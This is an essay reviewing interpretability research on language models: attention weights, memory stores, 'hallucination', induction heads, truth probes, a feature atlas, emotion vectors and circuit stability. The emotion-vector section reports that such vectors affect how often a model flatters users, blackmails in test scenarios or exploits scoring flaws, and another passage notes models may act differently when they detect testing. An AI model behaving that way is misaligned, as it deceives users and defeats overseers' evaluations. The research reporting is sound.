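People attend to a face, a voice or a line of thought, whereas an attention head assigns weights to positions in a text. The numbers at one position may reflect several words, because earlier layers have already combined information from different positions. The softmax gives a nonzero weight to every position that a token may draw on. Each head in a layer computes its own weights for every token, and the heads may give the most weight to quite different positions, so the layer has no single focus.

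Many psychologists connect attention with limited capacity. A person who concentrates on one conversation at a party avoids the effort of following the others. The weights in a head must add up to one, so "Rex" can gain weight only if other tokens lose it. But the head still computes a score for every token, so giving a word almost no weight saves no work. Bahdanau and colleagues introduced attention to remove a bottleneck, by letting the network keep the whole sentence available.

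Wayne Wu's definition of attention as selection for action comes closer, because a model does respond, by producing the next token. But a large attention weight doesn't show that a head selected the information behind that response, since later layers may not use the head's output. To find out, a researcher would have to change that output and see whether the model's response changed. Neuroscientists faced the same problem when they silenced the superior colliculus in monkeys.

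### Do attention weights explain a model's answer?

Vaswani and colleagues suggested that attention "could yield more interpretable models". Other researchers were already colouring words by their attention weights to show why a network had given its answer. In 2019 several groups tested whether this use of the weights was justified.

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) describes a network that judged a film review to be negative and gave a large attention weight to the word "waste", which looks like a sensible reason for the judgment. The network made the same judgment when Jain and Wallace substituted a very different set of weights that favoured the word "was". Shuffling the weights at random typically changed the output by only 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

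They also compared the attention weights with a more direct measure of a word's importance, namely how much the output would shift if the word's representation changed slightly. The correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no relationship, averaged 0.37 for film reviews and only about 0.1 for telling hockey posts from baseball posts.

Most of these results came from an older kind of network that reads a text in both directions and carries information from word to word. The list of numbers at "waste" therefore also holds information about nearby words, so weight on that position isn't simply weight on that word. When Jain and Wallace used a simpler network that handled each word separately, the correlation rose to about 0.65 on both tasks. Mixing information across words probably accounts for much of the mismatch, and a transformer does this in every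 layer.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, altered the attention weights in trained networks and reached the milder conclusion that larger weights tend to matter more but are only a noisy guide to importance. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied that year that the critics had not shown attention to be useless as an explanation. They argued that a second set of weights that gives the same answer doesn't prove the first set irrelevant, especially if the network would never have produced the second set. They also proposed four tests of when attention can serve as an explanation. According to *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), one of these tests also turned up alternative weights, which suggests that attention is not always a faithful explanation.

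Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, tested with human participants whether seeing attention weights helps people. They considered only tasks where the weights agreed with other measures of importance, and concluded that attention still didn't work as an explanation.

Later work on transformers explained part of the trouble. In 2020 Goro Kobayashi and colleagues pointed out that a token's contribution depends on its value as well as its weight. If the value for "Rex" in the example were (0, 0), "Rex" would still have a weight of 0.665 but contribute nothing. This happens in real models. In 2023 Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues described "attention sinks", tokens at the start of a text that receive a lot of weight whatever they are. The weights have to add up to one, so some tokens must receive weight even when a head has nothing useful to pass on.

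Researchers still look at attention weights, mostly as a clue to where information might have moved, and then intervene to check whether it did. People might have found the highlights less convincing in 2019 if engineers had called the weights "averaging weights", because that name doesn't suggest that a network was considering the highlighted words.

### Four kinds of storage

*Attention Is All You Need* uses "memory" in at least three ways: in "long short-term memory", an older type of network; in the "memory constraints" of computer hardware; and in "memory networks" that answer questions. Today, a language model's "memory" could mean any of four kinds of storage.

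| Store | What writes to it | What reads it | How the contents disappear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Training | Every calculation the model makes | Further training overwrites them |
| Context | Users, tools and the model itself add tokens | The model, as it processes the text | The conversation ends, or software trims or summarises it |
| Cached keys and values | Each layer, as it processes a token | Attention heads, when they update later tokens | Software frees the space |
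| External store | An agent's software saves a note or file | A search copies entries into the context | Someone deletes the entry, or no search finds it |

The weights hold what the model learned in training, such as French grammar and the capital of Peru. They have no separate entry for each fact, so a developer can't simply look one up and delete it.

The context is the text a model takes as input, including its own earlier answers. Its maximum length varies from model to model.

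The cache saves time by storing the keys and values of earlier tokens, so the model doesn't have to compute them again for each new token. These keys and values stay the same as the text grows, because earlier tokens can't draw on later ones. If the software deletes the whole cache but keeps the text, the model can rebuild the cache and carry on as before. If the software discards only some entries to save space and never rebuilds them, later answers may get worse.

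An external store holds information outside the model. For example, an agent (a program that lets a model use tools) might save a note in a file and search for it weeks later. The note affects the model only when the software puts it back into the context.

Suppose someone tells a chatbot that her sister has moved to Lisbon. If the chatbot mentions Lisbon ten minutes later, the information was probably still in the context. If it does so in a new conversation the next month, the software most likely saved a note, although the developer might instead have trained the model on her earlier conversations. If she wants the information removed, deleting the note would be enough if the software had saved one, but it would not change the weights of a model trained on her conversations.

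The context and the weights are poor matches for human working memory and long-term memory, respectively. Neuroscientists separated knowledge of facts from skills because brain damage can impair one and spare the other, but training puts both into the same weights. H.M. could retain a number only by rehearsing it, whereas a number in a model's context stays there until the software removes it. The usual taxonomy of human memory also includes nothing like a cache that software can delete and rebuild exactly.

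Engineers could also tell the four stores apart without experiments, because they designed them. But they need experiments to find out how the weights hold a fact and whether facts and skills depend on different parts of the model.

### How "hallucination" changed its meaning

In psychiatry, a hallucination is an experience like seeing or hearing something that isn't there. In 2000 the computer vision researchers Simon Baker and Takeo Kanade used the phrase "hallucinating faces" for a useful technique, in which a program sharpened blurry pictures of faces by adding plausible detail that the original images didn't contain.

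By 2018, "hallucination" had come to mean an error. Anna Rohrbach and colleagues used the word for captions that mentioned objects missing from the picture, and Katherine Lee and colleagues used it for translations unrelated to the original sentence. In 2020, Joshua Maynez and colleagues divided the hallucinations in automatic summaries into those that misrepresent the source text and those that add something it doesn't contain. In each case, the researchers compared the output with its input.

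Once chatbots were widely used to answer questions, there was often no source text to check the answers against, and "hallucination" came to mean a confident false statement. In the best-known early example, New York lawyers submitted a brief in 2023 citing court cases that ChatGPT had made up. Floridi and Nobre still use something like the older meaning, describing hallucinations as departures from an accurate representation of the input data.

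The two meanings of "hallucination" can conflict. Suppose an article says that a bridge opened in Sydney, and a model's summary adds that it opened in 1932. If the date is correct, the summary contains a hallucination in the older sense but not in the newer one. If the article instead gives the wrong date and the summary repeats it, the reverse is true. A developer who reports that a model hallucinates less often should therefore specify which errors she counted.

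Andrew Smith, Felix Greaves and Trishan Panch argued in 2023 for replacing "hallucination" with "confabulation", a term that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, also favours. Neurologists use it for false memories that patients, often with amnesia, report without meaning to deceive. Made-up court cases look more like confabulation, since the model produces a fluent but baseless account rather than misperceiving something. "Hallucination" fits better when a model describes a dog that isn't in a photograph.

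But calling these errors "confabulation" also involves assumptions. A confabulating patient usually believes what he says, and doctors explain his errors by damage to a brain that once remembered properly. A language model that invents a court case may be working just as it did when its training ended, and it produces true citations by the same word-by-word prediction. Both terms also identify errors by their outward appearance, as "dropsy" identified illness by swelling, so applying either one doesn't establish whether the errors have one internal cause or several.

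### The induction head

Other terms in machine learning began as names for mechanisms that researchers found inside trained models. In 2021, Nelson Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied very small transformers and found attention heads that help continue repeated sequences. They called these heads "induction heads".

Suppose a story mentions "Clara Venn" and later repeats "Clara", and each name is one token. An induction head makes "Venn" more likely to come next, with help from a head in an earlier layer.

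1. When the model processes the first "Venn", the earlier head copies information about the previous token to that position. The numbers there now indicate that "Clara" came just before.
2. When the model reaches the second "Clara", the induction head produces a query that matches any position that came just after "Clara". The key at "Venn" matches, so that position receives a large weight.
3. The induction head copies information about "Venn" from that position, which raises the probability of "Venn" as the next token.

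This takes two steps in sequence, so it needs at least two layers. Researchers test for induction heads by giving a model a random string of tokens twice. A head qualifies if, the second time through the string, it puts its weight on the token that followed the current one the first time and makes that token more likely. Because the string is random, a head can pass the test without anything we would call reasoning. The definition doesn't require induction in the philosopher's sense, which is reasoning from past cases to new ones, although the name suggests it.

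In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues made the bolder claim that induction heads might account for much of in-context learning, the way a model's predictions improve as it gets further into a text. The heads appeared abruptly early in training, just as this ability improved sharply. Removing them from small models greatly weakened the ability, but the evidence for large models was mostly correlational. In 2025 Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt reported that a different type of head mattered more when models learned a task from a few examples. This weakened the bolder claim but didn't change the definition of an induction head as one that passes the repetition test.

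We can test such names by replacing them with McDermott's "G0034". Elhage's account loses nothing if "induction head" becomes "G0034", because it describes only which positions the head gives weight to and which token it makes more likely. Renaming "attention" doesn't change the transformer's formula either. But "the network attended to the word 'waste'" stops sounding like a reason for the network's output when it becomes "the network gave the word 'waste' a high G0034 weight".

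"Attention" in the engineers' sense and "induction head" also require different evidence. We can check that a transformer has attention in the engineers' sense just by reading its code, and no discovery about human perception could show that the engineers were wrong. We can't learn from the code whether a model has induction heads, because they form during training and the next model might not have any. Researchers have to look for them and test what they do, and "induction head" names a kind only if findings about some of these heads hold for others. Anyone who claims that a model has attention in the psychologist's sense needs evidence of this sort too.

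## What has been found when human mental categories are looked for inside language models?

Researchers found induction heads before naming them, but many studies start with a category from human psychology, such as belief, jealousy or hallucination, and look for something inside a model that matches it. They usually find a match, but it is harder to tell whether the category fits the model or whether the same search would have found a match for almost any category.

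### How one truth direction became two

If researchers could tell from a model's activations whether it treats a statement as true, they might detect when it gives answers it represents as false. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a classifier on a model's activations for true and false statements, and the classifier also worked on topics left out of its training. Results like this suggested that models have a "truth direction", a direction in their activations that separates true statements from false ones.

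Such classifiers then failed when Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested them on sentences containing "not". Friedman and Duede (*Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, 2026) conclude that whatever the classifiers had detected was not general enough to count as truth. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark had more success with larger models. They found a direction in the models' activations that carried over from one set of statements to another, and by changing activations along it they could make a model treat a false statement as true.

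In 2024 Lennart Bürger and two colleagues explained the earlier failures by replacing the single direction with two. One, which we can call g, separates true from false statements in general. The other, p, also depends on whether the statement is affirmative or negated. If we ignore everything else in the activations, the four kinds of statement lie at these points:

| Statement | True? | Position |
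|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | g + p |
| Paris is in Spain | No | −g − p |
| Paris is not in Spain | Yes | g − p |
| Paris is not in France | No | −g + p |

A probe trained only on affirmative statements sees the first two rows and learns the direction g + p, which separates them perfectly. To score a new statement, it multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds up the products. For "Paris is not in Spain" this gives

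(g + p) · (g − p) = |g|² − |p|²

where |g| and |p| are the lengths of the two directions. If the lengths are equal, the score is zero. "Paris is not in France" also scores zero, so the probe can only guess. If p is longer than g, the probe gets both negated statements wrong. Bürger and colleagues trained on affirmative and negated statements together, which let them separate g from p, and reported about 94% accuracy.

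The table also suggests that p represents whether a statement would be true if we ignored the word "not", since p is positive for the first and last statements, the two that meet this condition. English has no ordinary word for this property, and researchers probably would not have thought to look for it before the first probes failed.

This is a small case of splitting, much like the splitting of memory. In both cases, a category worked on the usual examples but failed on a new kind, and the pattern of failures showed where to divide it. But even g may not represent truth, because, as Friedman and Duede point out, a label such as "widely believed by experts" would apply to nearly the same sentences. To tell the two apart, researchers would need statements about which experts are wrong.

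A network trained on the board game Othello shows how much the choice of category can matter. The network learned to predict legal moves from records of games, without being given the board. Kenneth Li and colleagues needed fairly complex probes to find a representation of which squares held black discs and which held white. Neel Nanda and colleagues got good results with much simpler probes by testing whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. The network predicts moves for both sides, so "mine" and "yours" are more useful for this task than "black" and "white".

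Even when a category is well chosen, finding it in a model supports only limited conclusions. Wu (2026), in *Map Users and Mapmakers*, accepts that the Othello network represents the board and uses it to predict moves. But the results don't show that the network could work out the rules of an unfamiliar game, just as being able to plan a route on a map doesn't show that someone could survey a new town.

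### An atlas of a model's features

In July 2026 Zhongxiang Sun and colleagues presented a much more ambitious search in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, which applies brain-mapping methods to a whole model. They built an atlas for each of three fairly small models: Google's Gemma2-2B and Gemma2-9B-IT, and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Most of the results come from Gemma2-2B, the smallest.

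1. They collected 5,683 conference papers about language models and extracted the abilities that the papers discussed. After merging similar terms they had 45 "cognitive capabilities", including attention, verification and ethical reasoning. They linked each capability to the tests that the papers used to measure it.
2. They ran questions and answers from these tests through the model and recorded which sparse-autoencoder features were active during each sentence of the answers. Gemma2-2B has about 426,000 such features. They discarded those that were rarely active or that responded to nearly everything.
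3. They grouped the remaining features according to which sentences activated them, with a slight preference for keeping nearby layers together. They call each group a "parcel", after the parcels into which neuroscientists divide the cortex. A model's parcels have no location, and one parcel can span many layers.
4. A language model read the keywords and the 50 examples that activated each parcel most strongly, then wrote a name and a description. The names include "Contradiction Analysis" and "Celebrity Knowledge Retrieval".
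5. They linked parcels to capabilities using three kinds of evidence: how active a parcel was on the capability's tests, how much strengthening or suppressing the parcel changed the probability of the correct answer, and how similar the two written descriptions were.

The atlas of Gemma2-2B has 270 parcels. Sun and colleagues tried every multiple of ten from 10 to 300 and chose the number with the best overall score. The statistical quality of the grouping made up 40% of that score. The other 60% depended on how good and how distinct the parcels' descriptions were, which a language model helped to judge. So 270 is a convenient level of detail rather than a count of the parts in the model's mind.

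To check that the parcels were coherent, the researchers compared the texts that activated them most strongly. On a similarity scale where 1 means the same meaning, texts from the same parcel averaged 0.638 and texts from different parcels averaged 0.433. The grouping is evidently not arbitrary, but coherence alone doesn't show that a parcel performs a mental function, because a parcel that responded to any sentence about football would also pass this test.

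The comparison between models is more informative. The researchers used the written descriptions to match each parcel in one model with its closest counterpart in another. On held-out text, activity in one parcel predicted activity in the other much better for matched pairs than for random pairs. A language model could also use the descriptions to predict which parcels would be active on 40 held-out datasets, and its predictions were better than with several simpler kinds of grouping. These results support the labels, because labels unrelated to the parcels' activity would have failed these tests.

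The intervention results need more caution. Suppressing the parcels linked to a capability lowered the probability of correct answers more than suppressing unrelated parcels did. But the researchers had already used the effects of intervention to choose the links, so this test partly repeats the measurement that selected them. In another test, they strengthened single parcels and measured whether the model's output moved closer to the parcel's description. They tried several strengths, counted the best result for each example, and left out examples where the text didn't change, which tends to make the parcels look more effective than they are.

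### Is "hallucination" more than one thing?

In the atlas, Sun and colleagues also studied hallucination, meaning false answers to questions. They compared true and false answers on two datasets, TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, and NQ-Open, which has 3,610 plain factual questions.

On TruthfulQA, parcels labelled as checking facts were more active during true answers, and parcels labelled as retrieving information were more active during false ones. Sun and colleagues infer that the model produced the false answers by retrieving a familiar association and failing to check it. On NQ-Open, several of the retrieval parcels were more active during true answers, and coordination between some of them was weaker during false ones. They conclude that the model was still retrieving information when it gave false answers, but failed to coordinate this with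 understanding the context, checking the facts and producing an answer.

The "Country Identification" parcel was about 39 units more active in false answers than in true ones on TruthfulQA, but about 40 units more active in true answers on NQ-Open. Researchers who gave the two datasets equal weight would have found almost no difference and concluded that the parcel had nothing to do with hallucination. A developer who treats hallucination as a single category could also miss that suppressing this parcel might reduce one kind of error and increase the other.

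But at least part of this pattern may have a simpler explanation in what the answers were about, because the researchers measured activity while the model was producing them. A true answer to a TruthfulQA question often denies something, while a false one may name a country that people wrongly associate with the topic. On NQ-Open, naming a country is often correct. "Country Identification" could behave as it did simply because it responds to country names.

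Steering can help decide between these explanations. Sun and colleagues strengthened the parcels that had been more active in true answers and suppressed those that had been more active in false ones. Accuracy rose on both datasets, so the parcels have some influence on whether an answer is true. A stronger test would apply each dataset's treatment to the other dataset. If strengthening the fact-checking parcels reduced errors only on TruthfulQA, and strengthening the retrieval parcels reduced them only on NQ-Open, researchers would have a double dissociation like those used to divide memory into separate systems.

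There may also be more than two kinds of error. Sun and colleagues found two patterns in the two datasets they examined in detail, which they chose because the questions differ, so another dataset might reveal a third.

### How much the atlas assumed

The parcels came from the model's activity, so they could in principle have conflicted with the vocabulary of machine learning. The researchers took the capabilities from papers, and no later step could reject one, so the capabilities could not have conflicted with that vocabulary. The method ranks the parcels for each capability, so every capability gets a top ten. Gessell's imaginary neuroscientist, who finds brain regions for Kant's faculties, could add "the faculty of judgment" to the list and get ten parcels for it.

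The descriptions make this problem worse. Half of the score linking a parcel to a capability comes from the similarity of their written descriptions, so a parcel whose label mentions logic will tend to be linked to "logical reasoning" partly because of the wording. The same language model wrote the labels, helped to judge whether they overlapped and helped to match parcels across models, so one misunderstanding could affect several steps. Three people checked a sample of 60 parcel descriptions, which gives some protection.

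The atlas also leaves out rare features, though features for rare behaviour may be the ones a safety researcher most wants to find. In the Gemma models, the researchers discarded any feature active in less than 3% of the samples. The hypothetical deception feature discussed earlier, active on 288 of 10,000 texts, would have fallen just below that limit.

Some of the broader groupings are doubtful too. Sun and colleagues classify both refusal failure (complying with a harmful request) and sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user) as failures of "behavioural control". But on one set of harmful requests, steering Gemma2-2B raised its rate of correct refusals from 38.3% to 98.6%, while a similar treatment lowered its rate of sycophantic feedback only from 59.1% to 57.3%. If we should be able to predict from a category which treatments will work, these two failures don't obviously belong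 in the same one.

Detecting a failure does not always require cognitive categories either. A detector based on the atlas scored 1.000 at identifying answers that rely on social stereotypes in Gemma2-2B, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but an ordinary probe that used no parcels or capabilities scored 0.999. The atlas had a clearer advantage in detecting hallucination, where it beat the methods it was compared with, though its average score was only 0.681 in the smallest model and 0.840 in Gemma2-9B-IT.

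Results from one model may not hold for another. Steering raised the rate of unbiased answers about disability from 56.2% to 88.8% in Gemma2-2B, but lowered it from 88.4% to 84.8% in Gemma2-9B-IT. The larger model had less room to improve, which may explain the lack of a gain. But because steering lowered the rate in a model only a few times larger, these results are weak evidence of how it would affect the much larger models that most people use.

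Sun and colleagues also compared the atlas with human brains. Parcel activity in Gemma2-2B predicted brain activity in people listening to stories somewhat better than standard measures of the model's activity, with an average correlation of 0.407 against 0.367. The researchers then compared written descriptions of the parcels with descriptions of brain regions that used terms from the Cognitive Atlas, and matched a region associated with episodic memory to a parcel for recalling entities. They warn against taking such matches literally. A person may have to remember something from earlier in a story, but a model can often find it in the text still in its context.

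### Representing an emotion and being in one

A chatbot needs some representation of sadness to reply sensibly to someone who says her dog has died, just as a novelist needs one to write about a grieving widow. Neither has to be in a state that works like sadness. When a feature labelled "sad" becomes active, it is easy to confuse representing sadness with being in such a state.

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. For each of 171 emotion words, they had the model write 1,200 short stories in which a character feels that emotion. They averaged the model's activations over each word's stories and subtracted the average for all the emotions. They also removed patterns common in emotionally neutral text. The result was one direction, or "emotion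 vector", for each word.

The vectors respond to what a text means as well as to its wording. A message about a dog's death activated the "sad" vector though it didn't contain the word. When the researchers changed only the dose in a message about taking a painkiller, the emotion vectors responded differently to safe and dangerous amounts. This is good evidence that the model represents emotions, but here the emotions are the user's, or those her situation would suggest.

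To test whether the vectors affect the model's own choices, Sofroniew and colleagues had it choose between two activities at a time from a list of 64, then used the choices to give each activity a chess-style rating. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, formatting data 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. They then added an emotion vector to the activations for half of the activities. Adding "blissful" raised their ratings by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. Across the 35 vectors tested, the more active a vector had been for highly rated activities, the more adding it tended to raise the ratings (a correlation of 0.85).

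The vectors clearly influence the model's choices, but this experiment doesn't show that the model was in a blissful state. The researchers added the vector only at the words describing certain activities, so they may have made those activities seem blissful without changing the model's own state. Similarly, a person who reads a glowing review of one restaurant may prefer that restaurant without being in a better mood, whereas a good mood tends to make most options seem better.

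Sofroniew and colleagues also report that emotion vectors affect how often the model flatters users, resorts to blackmail in test scenarios, or exploits flaws in how a task is scored. These results come closer to showing a state that works like an emotion, because they concern what the model does in its role as an assistant. The researchers call behaviour "functional emotions" when it is modelled on that of a person influenced by an emotion and is produced by representations of emotion concepts, but they do not claim that the model feels anything.

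The vectors meet most of Adolphs and Anderson's stricter definition of emotion reasonably well. But that definition also requires an emotion to outlast its cause, and Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting activity that tracks the assistant's emotion. The vectors track whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text, which may be a character's or the user's. The model can still draw on earlier emotional passages through its attention heads, so its behaviour may show some persistence without a persistent internal state.

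*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) objects that sorting situations and shaping outputs are only a small part of what emotions do for people. It adds that consistent, separate representations for each emotion fit badly with neuroscience, which has found that brain activity during the same human emotion varies considerably between occasions. The first objection is persuasive. The second is harder to assess, because the method produces one vector per emotion word however much the individual stories vary. Classifiers trained on brain scans have the same limitation. A fairer comparison would measure how much the model's activations vary from one sad story to the next.

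Luo Lab's *how emotions affect llms*, a comment from a Stanford neuroscience laboratory, calls it debatable whether emotional computations in a model can teach us about those in brains.

### Taking jealousy apart

Shou and Guan (2026), in *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models*, looked for the components of a single emotion, jealousy. They started from a distinction made by the psychologists Peter Salovey and Judith Rodin between jealousy over a relationship, in which someone fears losing a partner to a rival, and the jealousy people feel when somebody outdoes them. Shou and Guan studied only the second kind, which many people would call envy.

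Psychological theory suggests two main conditions for jealousy: another person does better, and the comparison is in an area that matters to one's sense of who one is. A keen violinist may envy a better violinist but not a better cook. For jealousy itself and for each condition, Shou and Guan used 200 pairs of short scenes meant to differ only in that respect, and took the average difference in a model's activations as its direction. They then removed the overlap between the directions, estimated how much each condition contributed to jealousy, and strengthened or suppressed each one to see how the model's judgments changed.

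Across eight models, they conclude that the other person's superiority triggers jealousy and that personal relevance strengthens it. They describe jealousy as a "linear combination" of the two, but also call relevance a "multiplier". Taken literally, a linear combination means that relevance adds to jealousy even when nobody has done better, while a multiplier has no effect without a superior rival, which is closer to the psychological theory. Scenes about a violinist with no rival could help distinguish the two.

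Shou and Guan also varied a detail that should have no connection with jealousy, whether the scene takes place on a Tuesday or a Thursday. Nobody should trust a method that gives the day of the week as much weight as a rival's success. Anyone compiling an atlas could similarly add a few invented capabilities and check that they receive weaker links than the real ones. The weekday is an easy test to pass, though. A general sense that something unpleasant has happened would be a more serious alternative to "superiority", since the scenes with a successful rival are also worse for the main character.

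The match with human psychology is also less surprising given that models learn from novels, advice columns and psychology textbooks, which all describe when people get jealous. Shou and Guan's results suggest that the models have learned that pattern and use it to judge scenes. Shou and Guan propose suppressing these directions to reduce harmful rivalry among groups of AI agents, but they would need evidence that the directions also affect how an agent treats a more successful agent.

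### Do models' test scores fall into human abilities?

Researchers can also look for human categories without examining a model's internals, by checking which test scores correlate. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarise this with a general factor, and usually find narrower factors beneath it, such as acquired knowledge and reasoning about new problems.

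In 2023 Ryan Burnell and colleagues analysed the scores of 29 language models on 27 tasks. They found that three factors explained most of the differences between models, and called them reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. The first two sound like human abilities. The third reflects how well a model predicts text, and has no close equivalent in human intelligence tests.

David Ilić and Gilles Gignac (2024) studied a larger sample of 591 models, using 12 tests they chose to represent four abilities from research on human intelligence. They found a strong general factor, as in people. But the tests of domain knowledge and the tests of reading and writing formed a single factor, although the human research treats these as two separate abilities. So the human categories fit at the most general level, but less well at the level of specific abilities.

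Even the general factor may have a different explanation in models than in people, because larger models that learned from more text tend to score higher on every test. Ilić and Gignac found that larger models had higher general scores, with diminishing returns. Many public models are also slightly altered copies of one another, so 591 models provide much less independent evidence than 591 people.

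Factors describe differences between models, which may not correspond to parts within any one model. Expensive cars tend to have both better engines and better brakes, so a factor analysis of cars would probably group the two together, even though they are separate parts. To show that "reasoning" is one thing inside a model, researchers would need to find a mechanism shared by the reasoning tasks and interfere with it.

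### Is looking inside the right place to start?

Friedman and Duede think much of this research is wrong to start by listing the typical features of a folk category. They say researchers then look for an internal representation with those features and, if they find one, conclude that the model has the mental state. They consider this inference too fragile, because a representation can have all the listed features and still be something else.

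Friedman and Duede's main example is belief. Herrmann and Levinstein proposed that a representation counts as a belief only if it is generally accurate, coherent with the others, uniform across subjects, and used in producing the model's output. Friedman and Duede reply that what philosophers call acceptance could largely meet the same conditions. A defence lawyer may accept for the length of a trial that her client is innocent, and act on it, without believing it. A belief responds to evidence and stays much the same from one setting to another, while acceptance changes with what is at stake. Telling them apart requires varying the evidence and the stakes to see how the representation changes, which training a probe on sentences about cities doesn't do.

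A parallel has been drawn with neuroscience, where John Krakauer and colleagues argued in 2017 that researchers should study behaviour carefully before trying to explain it by brain circuits. For example, weakly electric fish find objects in the dark by producing an electric field, and adjust it when another fish's field interferes. Scientists had studied this response with signals that covered the whole fish. They realised only after watching the fish hunt that such broad signals mostly come from other fish, while prey produces narrow ones. When they tried narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

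Friedman and Duede propose treating conversation as a language model's natural environment and varying the training, prompts, available tools and earlier text. They cite a 2025 study by Jiayi Geng and colleagues, who asked models for their views on questions such as whether to ban single-use plastics, then had them choose between disposable and reusable utensils. Both the models' stated views and their choices shifted after they debated the subject or read about it. A developer can use that finding without deciding whether the models had beliefs.

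In one dispute about intention in language models, both sides accept the same experimental results but disagree about what it takes to intend something. When Claude writes a rhyming couplet, researchers can find features for a possible final word before the model reaches the end of the line. But features for an alternative, such as "cat" when the model has settled on "hat", also affect how it builds the line. The philosopher Iwan Williams takes this as a sign that the model lacks the commitment typical of human intentions. Friedman and Duede answer that people often carry out one plan in a way that keeps a second one open.

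This example also suggests a reply to Friedman and Duede. Nobody could have known from the finished couplet that "cat" had played a part in it, so behaviour alone would not have raised the question. Behaviour can also mislead, as they acknowledge, because a model may act differently when it detects that someone is testing it. And the behavioural signs they recommend can be weak evidence. They report that invented answers tend to read more like stories, but so do many accurate answers about history. A developer who relied on this sign would get false alarms, just as one who relied on a feature would.

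Friedman and Duede reasonably demand varied contexts, but researchers can vary the context while looking inside the model. They could raise the stakes in a conversation and check whether the truth direction still separates the same statements and still affects the answers. The truth direction improved in roughly this way. The first probes were as fragile as Friedman and Duede would expect. Other researchers found that they failed on a new kind of sentence, and a closer look at the activations showed why.

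Friedman and Duede think work on model internals can be part of the inquiry, but not all of it or even the largest part. They are most convincing about words such as "belief" and "intention", which describe how someone thinks and acts across many situations. Their objection is much weaker against Bürger's result, because two directions can separate true statements from false ones whether or not the model believes anything.

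## How do model internals differ from brains as a basis for a vocabulary?

Neuroscientists proposed that memory has declarative and procedural kinds 23 years after the 1957 report on H.M. Interpretability researchers took about a year from the first probes for a single truth direction to replace it with two. This was a much smaller revision, but it was also easier to make because researchers can run experiments on a language model that nobody can run on a brain. Other differences between models and brains make it harder to settle on a vocabulary.

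### Complete access

Scoville could not remove H.M.'s hippocampus without taking some neighboring tissue, and nobody could put it back to see whether his memory returned. Anyone who has a model's weights can record every activation, change a single number and run the same text again to see the effect. The first run doesn't alter the model, whereas a person may tire or learn between trials.

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, used a test that depends on this access. They gave models sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". They then looked for the smallest set of connections, called a circuit, that could preserve at least 80% of the model's performance on this task without the rest. To check a circuit, they left its connections alone and fed all the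 others activity from a sentence in which Mary gives the drink, which pushes the model towards "John". If the model still rates "Mary" as more likely, the circuit is sufficient for the task. Such circuits often contain less than 5% of a model's connections, so the test often changes the activity in more than 95% of them, which no surgeon could do in a patient's brain.

This access makes a proposed category much easier to test. If someone claims that two tasks draw on one mechanism, other researchers can find the circuit for each task, disrupt one and see whether performance drops on both. But they can't learn which categories to propose from access alone, just as Jonas and Kording couldn't learn how a microprocessor worked from complete recordings of it. Running many easy experiments also produces more false discoveries. Someone who checks 10,000 features against a meaningless property, using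 a test with a 1% false positive rate, should expect about 100 to pass.

Access to a model's internals also depends on its developer. Companies keep the weights of many of their most capable models private, so outside researchers mostly study smaller ones.

### Training the same model again

A developer can train a network again on the same text in the same order and change only the random seed, which sets the starting values of the weights. If a category describes models of that design in general, and not an accident of one training run, researchers should find it again in the new model. Neuroscientists can't repeat a brain's development this way, and even identical twins, the closest equivalent, have different experiences.

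Before researchers can say they have found a component again in another model, they have to decide what would count as a match. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) suggests five grounds for calling components of two models the same, inspired by the ways neurophysiologists compare cells.

| Ground | Example for two attention heads |
|---|---|
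| Function | Both give most of their weight to the previous token |
| Position | Both are about halfway through the layers |
| Development | Both appear after about 2 billion tokens of training |
| Relation | Both pass information to an induction head |
| Configuration | Both have weights in the same region of the space of possible weights |

Trott then looked for heads that give weight to the previous token in nine training runs for each of four sizes of Pythia, a family of models released for research. These heads emerged at about the same point in training, after roughly 2 billion tokens, though somewhat earlier in the larger models. Their position varied more from run to run. This makes it harder to name parts of a model by location, as neuroscientists do with "hippocampus", which refers to the same structure in any healthy person. "Head 6 in layer 4" may have different functions in two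 models trained from the same design.

Even within a single training run, a task can move from one attention head to another. Tigges and colleagues followed Pythia models through 300 billion tokens of training, using versions that the developers had saved. In a model with 160 million weights, one head began copying the correct name in sentences like the one about John and Mary after about 4 billion tokens, then abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. When heads stopped doing a task in this way, other heads tended to take it over.

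The model's method for completing the sentence stayed much the same during training. Some attention heads detect which name appears twice, others use this to steer the model away from the repeated name, and others copy the remaining one. Versions of the model up to 17 times larger used similar steps, though the smallest model lacked one type of head that the others had. A name for the procedure would therefore have stayed accurate throughout training and across model sizes, unlike a name for an individual head.

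Tigges and colleagues checked the procedure this closely for only one simple task, and all their models came from one family. They warn that a harder task, which a model could do in many ways, might show less consistency.

Later work gives more reason for caution about the parts. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers from scratch up to 50 times for each design. They compared each head's attention weights on 100 prompts with those of the most similar head in the same layer of another run. In one eight-layer design, the average similarity was about 1.0 (identical) in the first layer but only about 0.70 in the fifth. In later layers, the heads that matched poorly also tended to matter more to the model's performance, although the correlations were weak. So the heads that most need names may be the hardest to find in another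 model.

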